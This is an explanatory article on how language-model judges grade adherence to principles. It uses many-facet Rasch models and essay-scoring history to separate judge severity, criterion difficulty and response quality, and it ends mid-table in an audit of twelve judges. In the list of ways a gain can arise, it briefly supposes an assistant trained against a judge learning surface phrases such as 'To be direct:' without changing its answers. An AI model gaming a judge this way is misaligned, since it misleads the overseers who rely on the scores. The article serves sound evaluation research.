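# Separating judge severity, criterion difficulty and response quality when language models grade adherence to principles

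## How adherence to a principle is graded, and what a gain is meant to show

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Developers want the replies to have certain properties, such as honesty or brevity. One way to get them is to write principles, which are short statements of how a response should be, and to train or instruct the model to follow them. Researchers call a list of such principles a constitution. Someone then has to check whether the responses follow it. People can do this, but a single experiment may produce thousands of responses, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. In some recent work, the model that answers also proposes its own principles and uses them to revise its answers. The revised answers get higher grades, which researchers offer as evidence that the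 model has improved itself. Whether the grades are good evidence of this depends on how the grading works.

A hypothetical assistant has three principles: "be direct", "admit uncertainty" and "be concise". A traveller writes that she has four minutes to change trains at Crewe and asks whether she will make it. The first version replies with two paragraphs on how connection times vary and advises her to check the departure board. A later version replies that she probably will if her trains use neighbouring platforms, but that it does not know today's platforms.

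### What the judge receives

The judge's prompt contains the traveller's message, the assistant's response, a criterion and a scale. The criterion is the principle the judge scores the response against, and the scale sets which answers the judge may give.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of grading criteria for language models, reports that graded scales are the most common choice. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model scored its own draft from 1 to 5 on every principle in a constitution, including one that calls for "concise and direct" answers. If any score fell below 3, the model criticised the draft and rewrote it. In most published comparisons, a different model does the scoring. For the first Crewe answer, a judge might give 3 for directness, 4 for admitting uncertainty and 2 for concision, an average of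 3.0.

A yes-or-no verdict replaces "how direct is it?" with a check such as "does the response state whether she will make the train?" HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has 48,562 such checks, which 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 dialogues. Binary checks leave less room for one grader's 3 to be another's 4, and Chen and colleagues cite work in which these checks increased agreement between graders. They also cite a contrary result from tasks where completeness matters. Judges that weighed the whole response against a detailed set of criteria did better there than judges that checked one small item at a time, because the small items made large omissions harder to notice.

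Each format can be converted into the other. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, a follow-up to *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a judge score adherence to each principle from 1 to 5 and counted every 1 or 2 as a violation, which turned the five-point scores into a rate of yes-or-no failures.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses to the same message and picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge in the follow-up study received the whole constitution, the user's query and both responses, with an instruction not to favour length or fluency unless the constitution called for it. The win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins, with a tie counted as half a win. One of the trained models won 410 comparisons, tied 32 and lost 48 against its untrained counterpart, which was explicitly prompted to criticise and revise its answers, for a win rate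 of 86.9 per cent. This figure doesn't show how good either model is in absolute terms, because two poor models can produce the same win rate as two good ones.

### Where the principles come from

Developers wrote the early constitutions. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers published in 2022, a model criticised and revised its own answers against a fixed list of principles written by people, and learned from the revisions. Reinforcement learning on AI feedback followed. Developers still write such documents, and deliberative alignment, a more recent OpenAI method, trains models to reason over the text of safety specifications. Principles can also come from the public. Bell and colleagues took those for their follow-up from two collections of statements by ordinary people about what they want from AI systems, some as plain as "generate responses that are friendly".

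People who write principles by hand have to foresee the cases those principles will cover. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025) make this criticism in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* and survey alternatives. Several groups get principles from a stronger model. In IterAlign, for example, researchers prompt a model to give bad answers, and a stronger model such as GPT-4 proposes principles to address the weaknesses those answers reveal.

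The remaining source of principles is the model itself, which may propose a new one for each prompt or work from a standing list. Ramji and colleagues' method, Self-Taught Principle Learning, allows both. The model names a principle for each prompt, and a clustering step can then merge thousands of these into a few dozen. One model's list opens with "Directness and Assertiveness" and "Conciseness and Clarity", which are similar to the invented assistant's principles. The choice makes a considerable difference to grading. A standing list at least limits the grading of all responses to one known set of criteria, but when each prompt has a new principle, two responses that both score 4 may have been graded on different things.

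A self-chosen principle is one that a model proposes or selects, and a judge then grades that model's responses against it. This is easy to confuse with a setup in which the judge writes its own grading principles. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built such a judge in 2025. It is a reward model, meaning a model whose scores steer training or selection, and it generates principles and scores responses by them.

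An assistant that selects its own criterion may choose "be concise" because its answers are already short. When the judge invents the criterion, the choice need not favour the assistant's strengths, but the standard may change between responses. Some recent systems combine the two approaches, and Chen and colleagues describe training schemes in which a single model writes the criteria, produces the answers and scores them.

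### The examiner's problem

Anna writes an essay on the causes of the First World War in a history exam and gets 62. Ben writes on the Corn Laws in a different exam, marked by a different examiner, and gets 70. Nobody can tell from the two marks who wrote the better essay. Ben's examiner may be more generous, his question may be easier, or his essay may be better, and any combination of these could also explain the eight-mark difference.

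Each explanation corresponds to a quantity that also affects scores when a language model does the grading. Judge severity is a judge's general tendency to score the same responses lower than other judges do; leniency is the opposite. Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to score well on a criterion when response quality and the judge are held fixed. "Be concise" is probably easier than "admit uncertainty", because an assistant can shorten any answer but must recognise what it does not know before it can admit it. Response quality is how much a response has the property of interest, regardless of the judge or criterion. The judge's single score depends on all of these quantities, but only quality is a property of the response.

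This problem first arose in essay scoring, because essays have no answer key and large examinations produce more of them than one person can mark. In *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), the economist Edgeworth set out to estimate how far the results of competitive examinations depend on "the accident of one examiner rather than another". His best data were 400 English compositions, each marked by the same two examiners. The average mark was 227, and one examiner's marks were about 20 higher than the other's throughout. After Edgeworth removed this constant gap, the typical difference between two marks for the same composition (the root of the mean squared difference) was still 64, or 28 per cent of the average. He removed the gap because a difference that affects all competitors equally doesn't change their ranking. It can change their ranking when different candidates have different examiners,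 as Anna and Ben did.

Even examiners with the same training can give the same work very different marks. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two school papers to 200 American teachers and found that marks for a single paper could differ by 35 or 40 points. Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, repeated the exercise in one school district with teachers who had all been trained in the same scheme of writing traits. The 73 who marked on a 100-point scale gave the same essay marks from 50 to 96. Some of that spread has causes other than severity. Brimi had asked the teachers to decide for themselves how many points each trait was worth, so some of them were in effect marking on different criteria. The essay also argued that abortion should be illegal, and teachers' own opinions on the subject may have affected their marks.

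The literature on essay scoring calls human markers raters, and its central lesson is that raters should rotate among questions. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) point out that if one rater marks everybody's answers to one question and another rater marks everybody's answers to the next, nobody can tell from the marks whether a low average came from a hard question or a harsh rater. If raters rotate, the overlaps make it possible to estimate severity, difficulty and ability separately, as Linacre, Wright and Lunz did with a single equation.

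Their data came from a certifying examination for histotechnologists, the technicians who prepare tissue for the microscope. Each of 287 candidates received 15 ratings from 0 to 3, so the highest possible total was 45. One candidate scored 25 and another scored 33. After adjustment for the raters each happened to get, the candidate with 25 came out slightly more able, but the difference was far too small to be meaningful. A pass mark of 30 on the raw totals would have failed that candidate and passed the other.

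### What a gain asserts

A gain is the difference in score between a later and an earlier version of a model. If the earlier version of the Crewe assistant averaged 3.0 across its three principles and the later version scores 4 on each, the gain is one point. Someone who calls that gain self-improvement is making two further claims. The first is that response quality has risen, so that another competent judge would also find the later answers more direct, more concise and no less open about uncertainty. The second is that the model's work on its own principles caused the rise.

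The average can reach 4.0, or at least go up, in other ways:

- A more lenient judge that adds a point to everything turns the old scores of 3, 4 and 2 into 4, 5 and 3, on an answer that has not changed by a word.
- If the assistant drops "be concise" in favour of "be polite", on which the old answer already earns a 5, the scores become 3, 4 and 5 and the average is again 4.0.
- The frank opening of a new answer may impress the judge so much that its scores for the other criteria rise too, an effect known as halo.
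- A judge of ordinary severity may be soft on directness alone, and then a model that becomes blunter at the expense of everything else will gain.
- Judges may favour text from their own model family, and training can make the later version write more like that family.
- Training against a judge can teach the assistant to begin with "To be direct:" and carry on as roundabout as before.
- The later version may have had easier questions, or better luck with a small number of them.

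A comparison with human graders gives some idea of how much a result can depend on the judge. In their follow-up study, Bell and colleagues hired 162 people to repeat a sample of the judge's pairwise comparisons. The judge preferred the newly trained model in 91.3 per cent of cases, while the majority of annotators on each item preferred it in 85.3 per cent. They concede "the potential for a marginal judge bias" and note that the margins of error overlap.

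Taking a majority vote hides some of the disagreement. When every annotation is counted separately, on principles not used in training, people preferred the new model 76.0 per cent of the time and the judge preferred it 90.7 per cent of the time on the same items. Part of that wider gap must be ordinary human inconsistency, which moves any win rate towards 50 per cent. People and the judge agree that the trained model is better, so the direction of the gain seems reliable, but its size depends a good deal on who compares the responses and how the votes are counted.

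## The rating model that separates judge, criterion and response

Linacre and colleagues adjusted their candidates' marks with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre had published in 1989. A facet is anything that can raise or lower a score, such as the response, the criterion or the judge. The model estimates the quality of each response, the difficulty of each criterion and the severity of each judge, and it predicts a score by subtracting difficulty and severity from quality. This subtraction doesn't work reliably with percentages, so the model uses logits (log-odds).

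### From percentages to logits

Suppose a judge passes 73 per cent of an assistant's responses on the criterion "be direct", so the probability of a pass is 0.73. The odds are the probability of a pass divided by the probability of a fail, which is 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.0. A pass rate of 50 per cent has odds of 1 and a logit of 0. A pass rate of 27 per cent has a logit of about −1.0, because the probabilities of a pass and a fail are swapped.

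A judge lenient enough to raise a pass rate from 50 to 73 per cent can't also add 23 points to a pass rate of 90 per cent, because percentages stop at 100. In logits, the same leniency adds 1.0 in both cases, which raises the 90 per cent pass rate to 96.

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960, for tests whose answers are right or wrong. The log-odds of a right answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Linacre's version also subtracts the severity of whoever does the marking. For yes-or-no grading it reads:

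ln(P / (1 − P)) = quality − difficulty − severity

P is the probability that a particular judge passes a particular response on a particular criterion. The three terms on the right are the quantities from the examiner's problem, now in logits, so an extra half logit of quality changes the pass rate by the same amount as an extra half logit of leniency. The equation cannot represent a judge who is harsh only about concision, but researchers can add a term for that, as in some variants in Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations (Elliott & Buttery, 2022)*.

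### Eight pass rates

Suppose two judges grade two versions of an assistant on two principles. The old version has a quality of 0 and the new version 0.5. Judge A is lenient, with a severity of −0.5, and judge B is severe, at +0.5. Principle 1 is easy, with a difficulty of −0.5, and principle 2 is hard, at +0.5. When judge A grades the old version on principle 1, the equation gives 0 − (−0.5) − (−0.5) = 1.0, which corresponds to a pass rate of 73 per cent. The same calculation gives the pass rates for the other seven combinations.

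| Judge | Principle | Old version, logits | Old version, pass rate | New version, logits | New version, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 73% | 1.5 | 82% |
| A | 2 | 0.0 | 50% | 0.5 | 62% |
| B | 1 | 0.0 | 50% | 0.5 | 62% |
| B | 2 | −1.0 | 27% | −0.5 | 38% |
| Average | | 0.0 | 50% | 0.5 | 61% |

If a developer had judge B grade the old version on principle 2 and judge A grade the new version on principle 1, they would report a rise from 27 to 82 per cent, a gain of 55 points. The average over all four combinations of judge and principle rises by only 11 points. In logits, the developer's reported gain is 2.5, of which 1.0 comes from the change of judge, 1.0 from the change of principle, and 0.5, a fifth of the total, from the better model. If the judges and principles were swapped, the same improved model would appear to get worse, falling from 73 to 38 per cent.

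Even in the fair comparison, the gap in percentage points depends on the judge and the principle. The same half-logit difference in quality changes the pass rate by 9 points with judge A on principle 1 and by 12 points in the two middle rows, because pass rates change most when they are near 50 per cent. Two research groups could make equally large improvements and publish different gains only because one chose easier principles.

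The pass rates alone are enough to recover the differences between versions, judges and principles, by converting the rates to logits and subtracting. For the same judge and principle, the new version is always 0.5 logits above the old one. Judge A is always 1.0 above judge B for the same version and principle, and principle 1 is always 1.0 above principle 2 for the same version and judge. The rounded percentages in the table give these differences to within 0.03.

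Real pass rates also vary by chance. If each of the eight pass rates came from 100 separate responses, the standard error of the estimated gain would be about 0.15 logits, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gain of 0.5. Responses from the same assistant also differ in quality, so a full analysis usually gives each response its own quality term and then averages these terms for each version.

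### Scores from 1 to 5

For a graded scale, the model treats the score as a series of choices between neighbouring categories: 2 rather than 1, 3 rather than 2, and so on. Each of these steps has a threshold, which is how hard that step is:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold(k)

P(k) is the probability of a score of k. When quality minus difficulty minus severity equals the threshold between two neighbouring scores, the judge is equally likely to give either one.

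Suppose the four thresholds on a five-point scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. When judge A scores a response of quality 0 on principle 1, the first three terms of the equation again come to 1.0. Subtracting each threshold from 1.0 gives log-odds of 2.5 for a 2 over a 1, 1.5 for a 3 over a 2, 0.5 for a 4 over a 3, and −0.5 for a 5 over a 4. The most likely score is 4, with a probability of 42 per cent, and the average is 3.9. If judge B scores the same response on principle 2, the average is 2.1, almost two points lower.

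Thresholds need not be evenly spaced, and analysts estimate them from the data. A plain average of scores assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Niu, Bradley and colleagues say in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that evidence rarely supports this assumption.

Thresholds can even come out in the wrong order. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on a ten-item questionnaire about hate speech. On the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the estimated thresholds followed no consistent order, so some of the middle answers were never the most likely answer for any comment. The models still agreed well on the violence item (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.758), so high agreement between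 judges doesn't prove that all five points on their scale work as distinct levels.

### How software estimates the terms

Subtraction is enough when every combination of version, judge and principle has a pass rate. Most real data have gaps, and most analysts use a program such as Facets, which Linacre wrote. According to *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, a page from the program's publisher, Winsteps, a rater's total score contains all the information in the ratings about that rater's severity. The same is true of the total for each criterion and each person.

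The program starts with rough guesses and calculates the total that each judge, criterion and response should have if the guesses were right. Suppose each of the eight combinations above has 100 verdicts, and the program starts with every term at zero. The expected total for each judge is then 200 passes out of 400 verdicts. Judge A actually passed 267 and judge B 177, so the program lowers A's severity, raises B's and calculates again. It adjusts the terms for the principles and versions in the same way and stops when all the expected totals match the observed ones. The resulting values make the observed ratings most probable. A missing rating is not a problem in itself, because the program calculates expected totals only for ratings that exist.

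Every estimate has a standard error. Two of the histotechnology candidates had the same raw score, but after adjustment one scored 0.43 logits and the other −0.19. Each adjusted score was based on 15 ratings and had a standard error of 0.27, so even a gap this large could be due to chance (p = 0.1). The adjustment removes a known unfairness, but not the uncertainty that comes from having so few ratings.

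### What the ratings cannot settle

If both versions of the assistant were one logit better and both judges one logit more severe, all eight pass rates would stay the same. The ratings therefore determine only the differences between versions, between judges and between principles. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, point out that adding a constant to every difficulty and subtracting it from every severity also leaves the predictions unchanged. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

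Analysts usually solve this by choosing an origin, commonly by setting the average severity and the average difficulty to zero. Judge B is one logit more severe than judge A, so judge A's severity is −0.5 and judge B's is +0.5. By the same reasoning, principle 1 has a difficulty of −0.5 and principle 2 has a difficulty of +0.5. The quality of the old version must then be 0, because judge A's rating of it on principle 1 gives 1.0, which equals 0 + 0.5 + 0.5. An analyst who instead set judge A and principle 1 to zero would put the old version at 1.0 and the new one at 1.5. The gain is 0.5 either way, but a reader can interpret a quality of 1.5 only if the report states the origin.

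Even differences can be estimated only if the data overlap. Suppose judge B grades only the old version and judge A only the new one, each on both principles, and the new version comes out 1.5 logits higher on each. The new version could be 1.5 logits better with equally severe judges, 0.5 better with judge B one logit more severe, or no better at all with judge B 1.5 logits more severe. Grading another ten thousand responses in this pattern wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, but having judge A also grade the old version on principle 1 would. The two versions would then share a judge and a principle, and in this example the difference between them is 0.5 logits.

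The histotechnology examination was designed to have this kind of overlap. Its organisers divided the 15 questions into three groups of five and gave each group of a candidate's answers to a different rater. They varied the combination of three raters from candidate to candidate, so that every rater was linked to every other, directly or through a chain of shared candidates. Examination boards have to rely on such chains because human raters are expensive. When the judges are language models, a crossed design, in which every judge scores every response on every criterion, needs only computing time, so studies of self-improvement have little reason to omit it.

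No design, however, can reveal leniency that all the judges share. If judges A and B were both one logit more lenient than competent people, the old version's pass rates would be 88, 73, 73 and 50 per cent. An analysis that set the judges' average severity to zero would estimate the old version's quality at 1.0 instead of 0, and nothing in the ratings would look odd. This leniency would not change the estimated gain between versions, because it affects both equally. But if the judges shared a preference for something that only the new version does, such as opening with a blunt sentence, the rating model would count the whole effect as quality.

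Detecting this requires an outside anchor. Sachdeva and Boudol had one, because 11,143 people had already rated the same collection of 50,070 comments on the same questionnaire. They first estimated a scale from the nine language models' ratings alone. Only differences could be compared between this scale and the human one, so they shifted the human item difficulties until the sentiment item had the same difficulty on both. The two scales ranked the comments similarly, with a correlation of 0.916. But the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale, so the same distance in logits didn't mean the same thing on both. In a separate analysis, they fixed the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the human values, which let them measure each language model's severity relative to people instead of relative to the other eight models.

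### Checking the fit

The model generates all eight pass rates from four numbers: an overall level and the gaps between the two versions, the two judges and the two principles. Because there are more pass rates than numbers, the table can also be used to check the model. If the new version were 1.0 better according to judge A and 0.0 better according to judge B, no single gain would describe both, and the model would not fit the data.

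The common statistic for this is the mean square. For each rating, the analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected scores and divides by the variance the model predicts, then averages the results. When the expected pass rate is 73 per cent, a pass contributes 0.37 and a fail 2.7. If the judge does pass 73 per cent of such responses, the average is 1. A judge who tossed a coin would average about 1.5. Values well above 1 indicate erratic grading. Values well below 1 indicate grading that varies less than the model predicts, as when a judge gives almost everything a 3.

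Among the 15 raters in the histotechnology examination, the mean squares ranged from 0.78 to 1.33. The rater with the highest value had given the top mark in 386 of 530 ratings. When Linacre and colleagues allowed each rater a separate set of thresholds, this rater's mean square dropped to 1.04. The misfit was real, but allowing for it hardly changed the order of the candidates (the rank correlation between the two analyses was 0.998).

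Other checks test whether the estimates are precise enough to be useful. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted the equation separately to human raters of summaries and to language-model judges. It reported the residuals, which are the differences between actual and expected scores, and separation reliability, which measures how well the estimates distinguish one summary from another given the measurement error. It also confirmed that both groups used all five scores.

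Good fit shows only that the judges differ from one another in the simple way the equation allows. Judges who all make the same mistake fit very well. Niu and colleagues similarly note that agreement statistics can be high among raters who share a bias. Poor fit is more informative because it usually points to a particular judge or criterion to examine.

### Is the model too simple?

The equation assumes that all judges are equally good at telling strong responses from weak ones, an ability statisticians call discrimination. Some judges may be better at this than others. If judge A had twice the discrimination of judge B, the new version's gain in logits would be twice as large on A's verdicts as on B's. Judges may also use the scale differently, as the rater who gave 386 top marks did.

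Uto and Ueno generalise the many-facet model by multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by one number for the rater's consistency and another for the task's discrimination. They also give each rater separate thresholds. The graded response model, another alternative, also allows discrimination to vary. It predicts the probability of scoring at least k, whereas the Rasch model compares the probability of scoring k with that of the score just below it.

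To test the generalised model, Uto and Ueno had 34 university students write four essays each and grade one another's. They estimated each writer's ability from a few randomly chosen ratings, repeated this with other random choices and measured how well the estimates correlated. With five ratings per writer, the correlation was 0.597 for plain averages, 0.617 for a many-facet model with personal thresholds and 0.651 for the generalised model. With ten ratings, the correlations were 0.723, 0.764 and 0.774. The extra terms helped, but with ten ratings most of the improvement over plain averages came from the simpler model. Estimating each added term also takes data, and Uto and Ueno accept that a model with fewer terms should be more accurate if it fits.

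A more serious objection concerns repeated ratings of the same response. If 25 judges rate one answer to the traveller at Crewe, we get a very good estimate of what judges think of that answer, but we still have only one answer. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) shows that the many-facet model treats every rating as new evidence about the person's ability, so the standard error shrinks towards zero as raters are added, even though the person has answered no more questions.

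A simplified calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose an assistant's responses vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and each judgement adds random error of the same size. With ten responses and one judge, the standard error of the assistant's average quality is 0.45. With 25 judges on the same ten responses, it falls to 0.32, and adding more judges barely lowers it further. Someone who treated the 250 judgements as independent would report 0.09, and might then report an improvement that could easily be due to chance. Giving each response its own quality term removes part of the problem. However, the judges may still agree that a response is unusually good on one criterion, and the model treats each judge's agreement as independent evidence.

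The hierarchical rater model has two stages. In the first, each response has an ideal rating, the score that an unbiased and perfectly reliable rater would give. This rating depends on the person's ability and the difficulty of the question. In the second, each actual rater reports the ideal rating with some severity and some unreliability. Adding raters makes the ideal rating more certain, but it can't make the estimate of ability more precise than it would be if the ideal ratings were known.

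Linacre, in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, replies that the right treatment depends on what the raters are for. If they are independent experts with their own views of good work, each one adds information about the person, much as another question would. If they are scoring machines that ought to produce the same number, more of them add nothing to the measurement. He thinks human raters are a bit of both. He also faults the hierarchical model for adding a rater's leniency to the raw score, which can put a lenient rater's most probable rating above the top of the scale. Uto and Ueno also object that the number of ideal ratings to estimate grows with every person and task, and Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues (2021), in *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items*, warn that models of this type quickly become demanding or even unfeasible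 to compute.

Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) found that the hierarchical model consistently outperformed a standard model with no term for raters. This is a reason to model raters, but it does not show whether Patz or Linacre is right. For language-model judges, the argument of Patz and colleagues seems stronger, because several judges with the same instructions and scale are close to being scoring machines, and several runs of one judge certainly are. Money for grading is therefore better spent on new responses than on more verdicts about old ones.

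The equation also has a single quality term for all criteria. Suppose the new version gains 1.5 logits on principle 1, "be direct", and loses 0.5 on principle 2, "admit uncertainty". The average gain is again 0.5 logits, although the assistant has become more direct but worse at admitting uncertainty. Fitting each principle separately would show both changes. When there are many principles, analysts can search the residuals for groups of criteria that rise and fall together. They also check whether scores on different criteria agree, but agreement is ambiguous because halo can make distinct qualities look like one.

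These disputes reflect a disagreement about what a model is for. Most statisticians look for the model that best describes the data, and Uto and Ueno compare their candidates on that basis. In the Rasch tradition, by contrast, "the latent variable is the truth", as Winsteps puts it, and data that don't fit the model give a distorted picture of that variable. Sachdeva and Boudol therefore treat poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the definition of the property, and they would not add terms to the model until the fit improved.

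This advice is good for designing a set of criteria but risky for evaluating a claimed gain. When the hate speech questionnaire was being developed, human raters' thresholds on the genocide item were out of order, so its five answers were merged into two. But in the example of the blunter assistant, an analyst might discard "admit uncertainty" because it doesn't fit, and with it the only evidence that the model had become worse at something. Criteria should therefore be final before the comparison starts, and any that fit badly should stay in the results.

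### Correcting human ratings of AI summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the model to ratings that OpenAI collected for a study of summarisation. The data set has 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models trained in different ways, but also human writers and a method that copies an article's first three sentences. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

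Agreement between raters was poor to moderate. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. This is partly because most raters gave many 7s, which left little variation to agree about. Most raters had severities near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three others were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

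The adjustment changed the ranking of the models. By raw average, T5 ranked first, a model trained on human-written news summaries second, and one trained with human feedback third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the raters who scored the larger of these two models, including Rater 10, had been severe. They conclude that developers who rely on raw averages may choose the wrong system.

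The conclusion is plausible, but the new ranking is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a rater who is equally harsh to every source lowers all 19 scores and shouldn't change their order much. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model to each source separately, because they couldn't estimate a version with a term for the source. Separate fits have different zero points unless an anchor connects them, and the paper describes no anchor. Some of the change in ranking may therefore come from differences between the 19 zero points. They call the results "a proof-of-concept rather than a definitive measurement analysis". The differences between individual raters are the firmer finding, and a developer could act on them by retraining Rater 10.

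### One judge, four wordings

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) use a rating model to examine one judge at a time. They give the judge the same responses under four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors ("tsak" for "task"), one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. These versions take the place of the criteria or questions in an ordinary analysis. In their graded response model, each version has its own discrimination and thresholds, while each response has one quality under all four.

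Choi and colleagues derive two measures from this. Prompt consistency is based on how much estimated quality differs among responses that received the same score. They accept the judge as consistent if that spread varies by less than 10 per cent between wordings of the prompt. Marginal reliability is the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between responses rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and they require it to be at least 0.7.

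None of the seven judges tested, all models released in 2024 or 2025, met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o had a variation of 5 per cent when it scored the relevance of summaries, but 29 per cent on coherence. On fluency, the smaller GPT-4o-mini had a variation of 60 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4o. The rating scales caused some of the problems. When judges scored whether a line of dialogue sounds natural, reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with a three-point scale and from 0.91 to 0.95 with a five-point scale. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further improvement. More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to wording.

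These checks are inexpensive and need no human ratings, so anyone who reports a gain from a language-model judge could run them first. But Choi and colleagues claim too much when they describe the estimated quality as an intrinsic property of the response. They fit each judge separately and set the average quality to zero, which absorbs the judge's general severity into the scale's zero point. Using four wordings can cancel the quirks of any one wording, but the same judge applies them all. If that judge mistakes bluntness for directness, it will probably do so under all four, and its reliability will still look excellent. When Choi and colleagues compared the judges with people, the judges' scores on text tasks correlated with human scores at only 0.2 to 0.5.

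## Judge severity

In the rating model, a judge's severity is a fixed number of logits. When every judge scores every response, severity can also be calculated in points, as the average reference score minus the judge's average score on the same responses. The reference can be the mean of all the judges or, as for Sachdeva and Boudol's nine models, a set of human scores. A judge may be more lenient than most other judges and still be harsher than people, so any statement about severity has to include the reference.

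### Severity, scatter and compression

Suppose people score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three judges score the same answers.

| Answer | People | Severe judge | Scattered judge | Compressing judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

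The severe judge and the scattered judge are equally inaccurate, because both are off by one point on every answer. Adding a point to every score would correct the severe judge completely, but it would not help with the scattered judge, whose errors already cancel in the average.

Two judges can disagree because one is more severe or because their scores vary randomly, and the direction of their disagreements usually shows which. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model scored 25,600 responses that a model produced during training. They disagreed strongly on about a quarter of the responses, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score in 99.61 per cent of those cases. With random variation alone, each judge would have given the higher score about half the time. One answer correctly named a hormone but left out a related term that the criteria listed as essential. GPT-4o-mini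 gave it 4.00 and the DeepSeek model gave it 2.63.

Compression means using only part of the scale, typically the middle. The compressing judge in the table is lenient with the weakest answer and harsh with the strongest, so its average severity is zero, but it would still understate an improvement. If training made the first answer as good as the fourth, people's scores would rise by three points and this judge's by only one.

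Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found this pattern when models scored drawings of a clock face from 0 to 5, as clinicians do to screen for cognitive impairment. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score for 92 per cent of the drawings, about as often as the best purpose-trained system. But it tended to give a 1 to drawings that humans scored 0 and a 4 to those they scored 5, even after it was shown thirty scored examples, five for each level. When models judge written answers, their scores may instead cluster near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored pairs of responses in which the preferred one was already known. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred response the higher score in only 50.1 per cent of pairs, and ties were frequent.

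### Why correlation misses severity

To calculate a correlation, an analyst first subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores, which removes any constant severity. This is why the severe judge in the table has a perfect correlation with people despite getting every score wrong. The analyst then divides by each rater's standard deviation, so compressing the whole scale evenly also leaves the correlation unchanged. Constant severity doesn't affect rank correlations either.

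Weighted kappa, the usual agreement statistic in essay scoring, falls when two raters have different averages. But a low kappa could come from severity, leniency or scatter, and the difference between the averages shows which, while kappa alone doesn't.

### How much trained examiners differ

*Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) gives a human baseline for severity. TestDaF is a German test for foreigners who want to study in Germany. Its 29 writing raters were experienced teachers whom the organisers had trained, licensed and monitored, and two of them scored each of the 1,359 candidates. Their severities still covered 4.26 logits, about a third of the range of candidates' proficiency. If a rater of average severity were equally likely to give either of two neighbouring grades, the most lenient rater would choose the higher grade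 89 per cent of the time and the harshest 10 per cent.

Adjusting for severity changed the writing grades of 183 candidates, or 13.5 per cent. One candidate, whose raters included the harshest of the 29, averaged 4.33 and so got a grade of 4. Adjustment raised the score to 4.65 and the grade to 5. Another candidate, with two very lenient raters, averaged 4.50, and adjustment lowered the grade from 5 to 4. In the speaking test, the severities of 31 raters spanned 2.85 logits, and adjustment changed 17.1 per cent of grades.

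Most of these raters applied their own standards consistently, which makes it possible to adjust for their severity. The organisers later began basing grades on adjusted scores, and they now train raters more for consistency than for equal severity.

### An audit of twelve judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied the same methods to language models in a pre-registered audit, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. The audit used 2,377 essays from two public collections. The main collection contained 977 Portuguese essays that Brazilian students wrote as practice for the national school-leaving examination, ENEM, which awards up to 200 points on each of five competencies, or 1,000 in total. The other, ASAP, supplied 1,400 English essays, each with scores from two trained raters. Twelve judges from four companies scored every Portuguese essay three times.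 Eleven did the same for the English essays, because one company had withdrawn its model in the meantime. The audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores. The other eleven judges were harsher than the human graders, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Yet all twelve judges had correlations with the human scores between .47 and .56, so anyone who chose a judge by correlation would have seen almost no difference between them.

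| Judge | Average difference from people | Correlation | Typical error | Error without the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | 183 | 180 |
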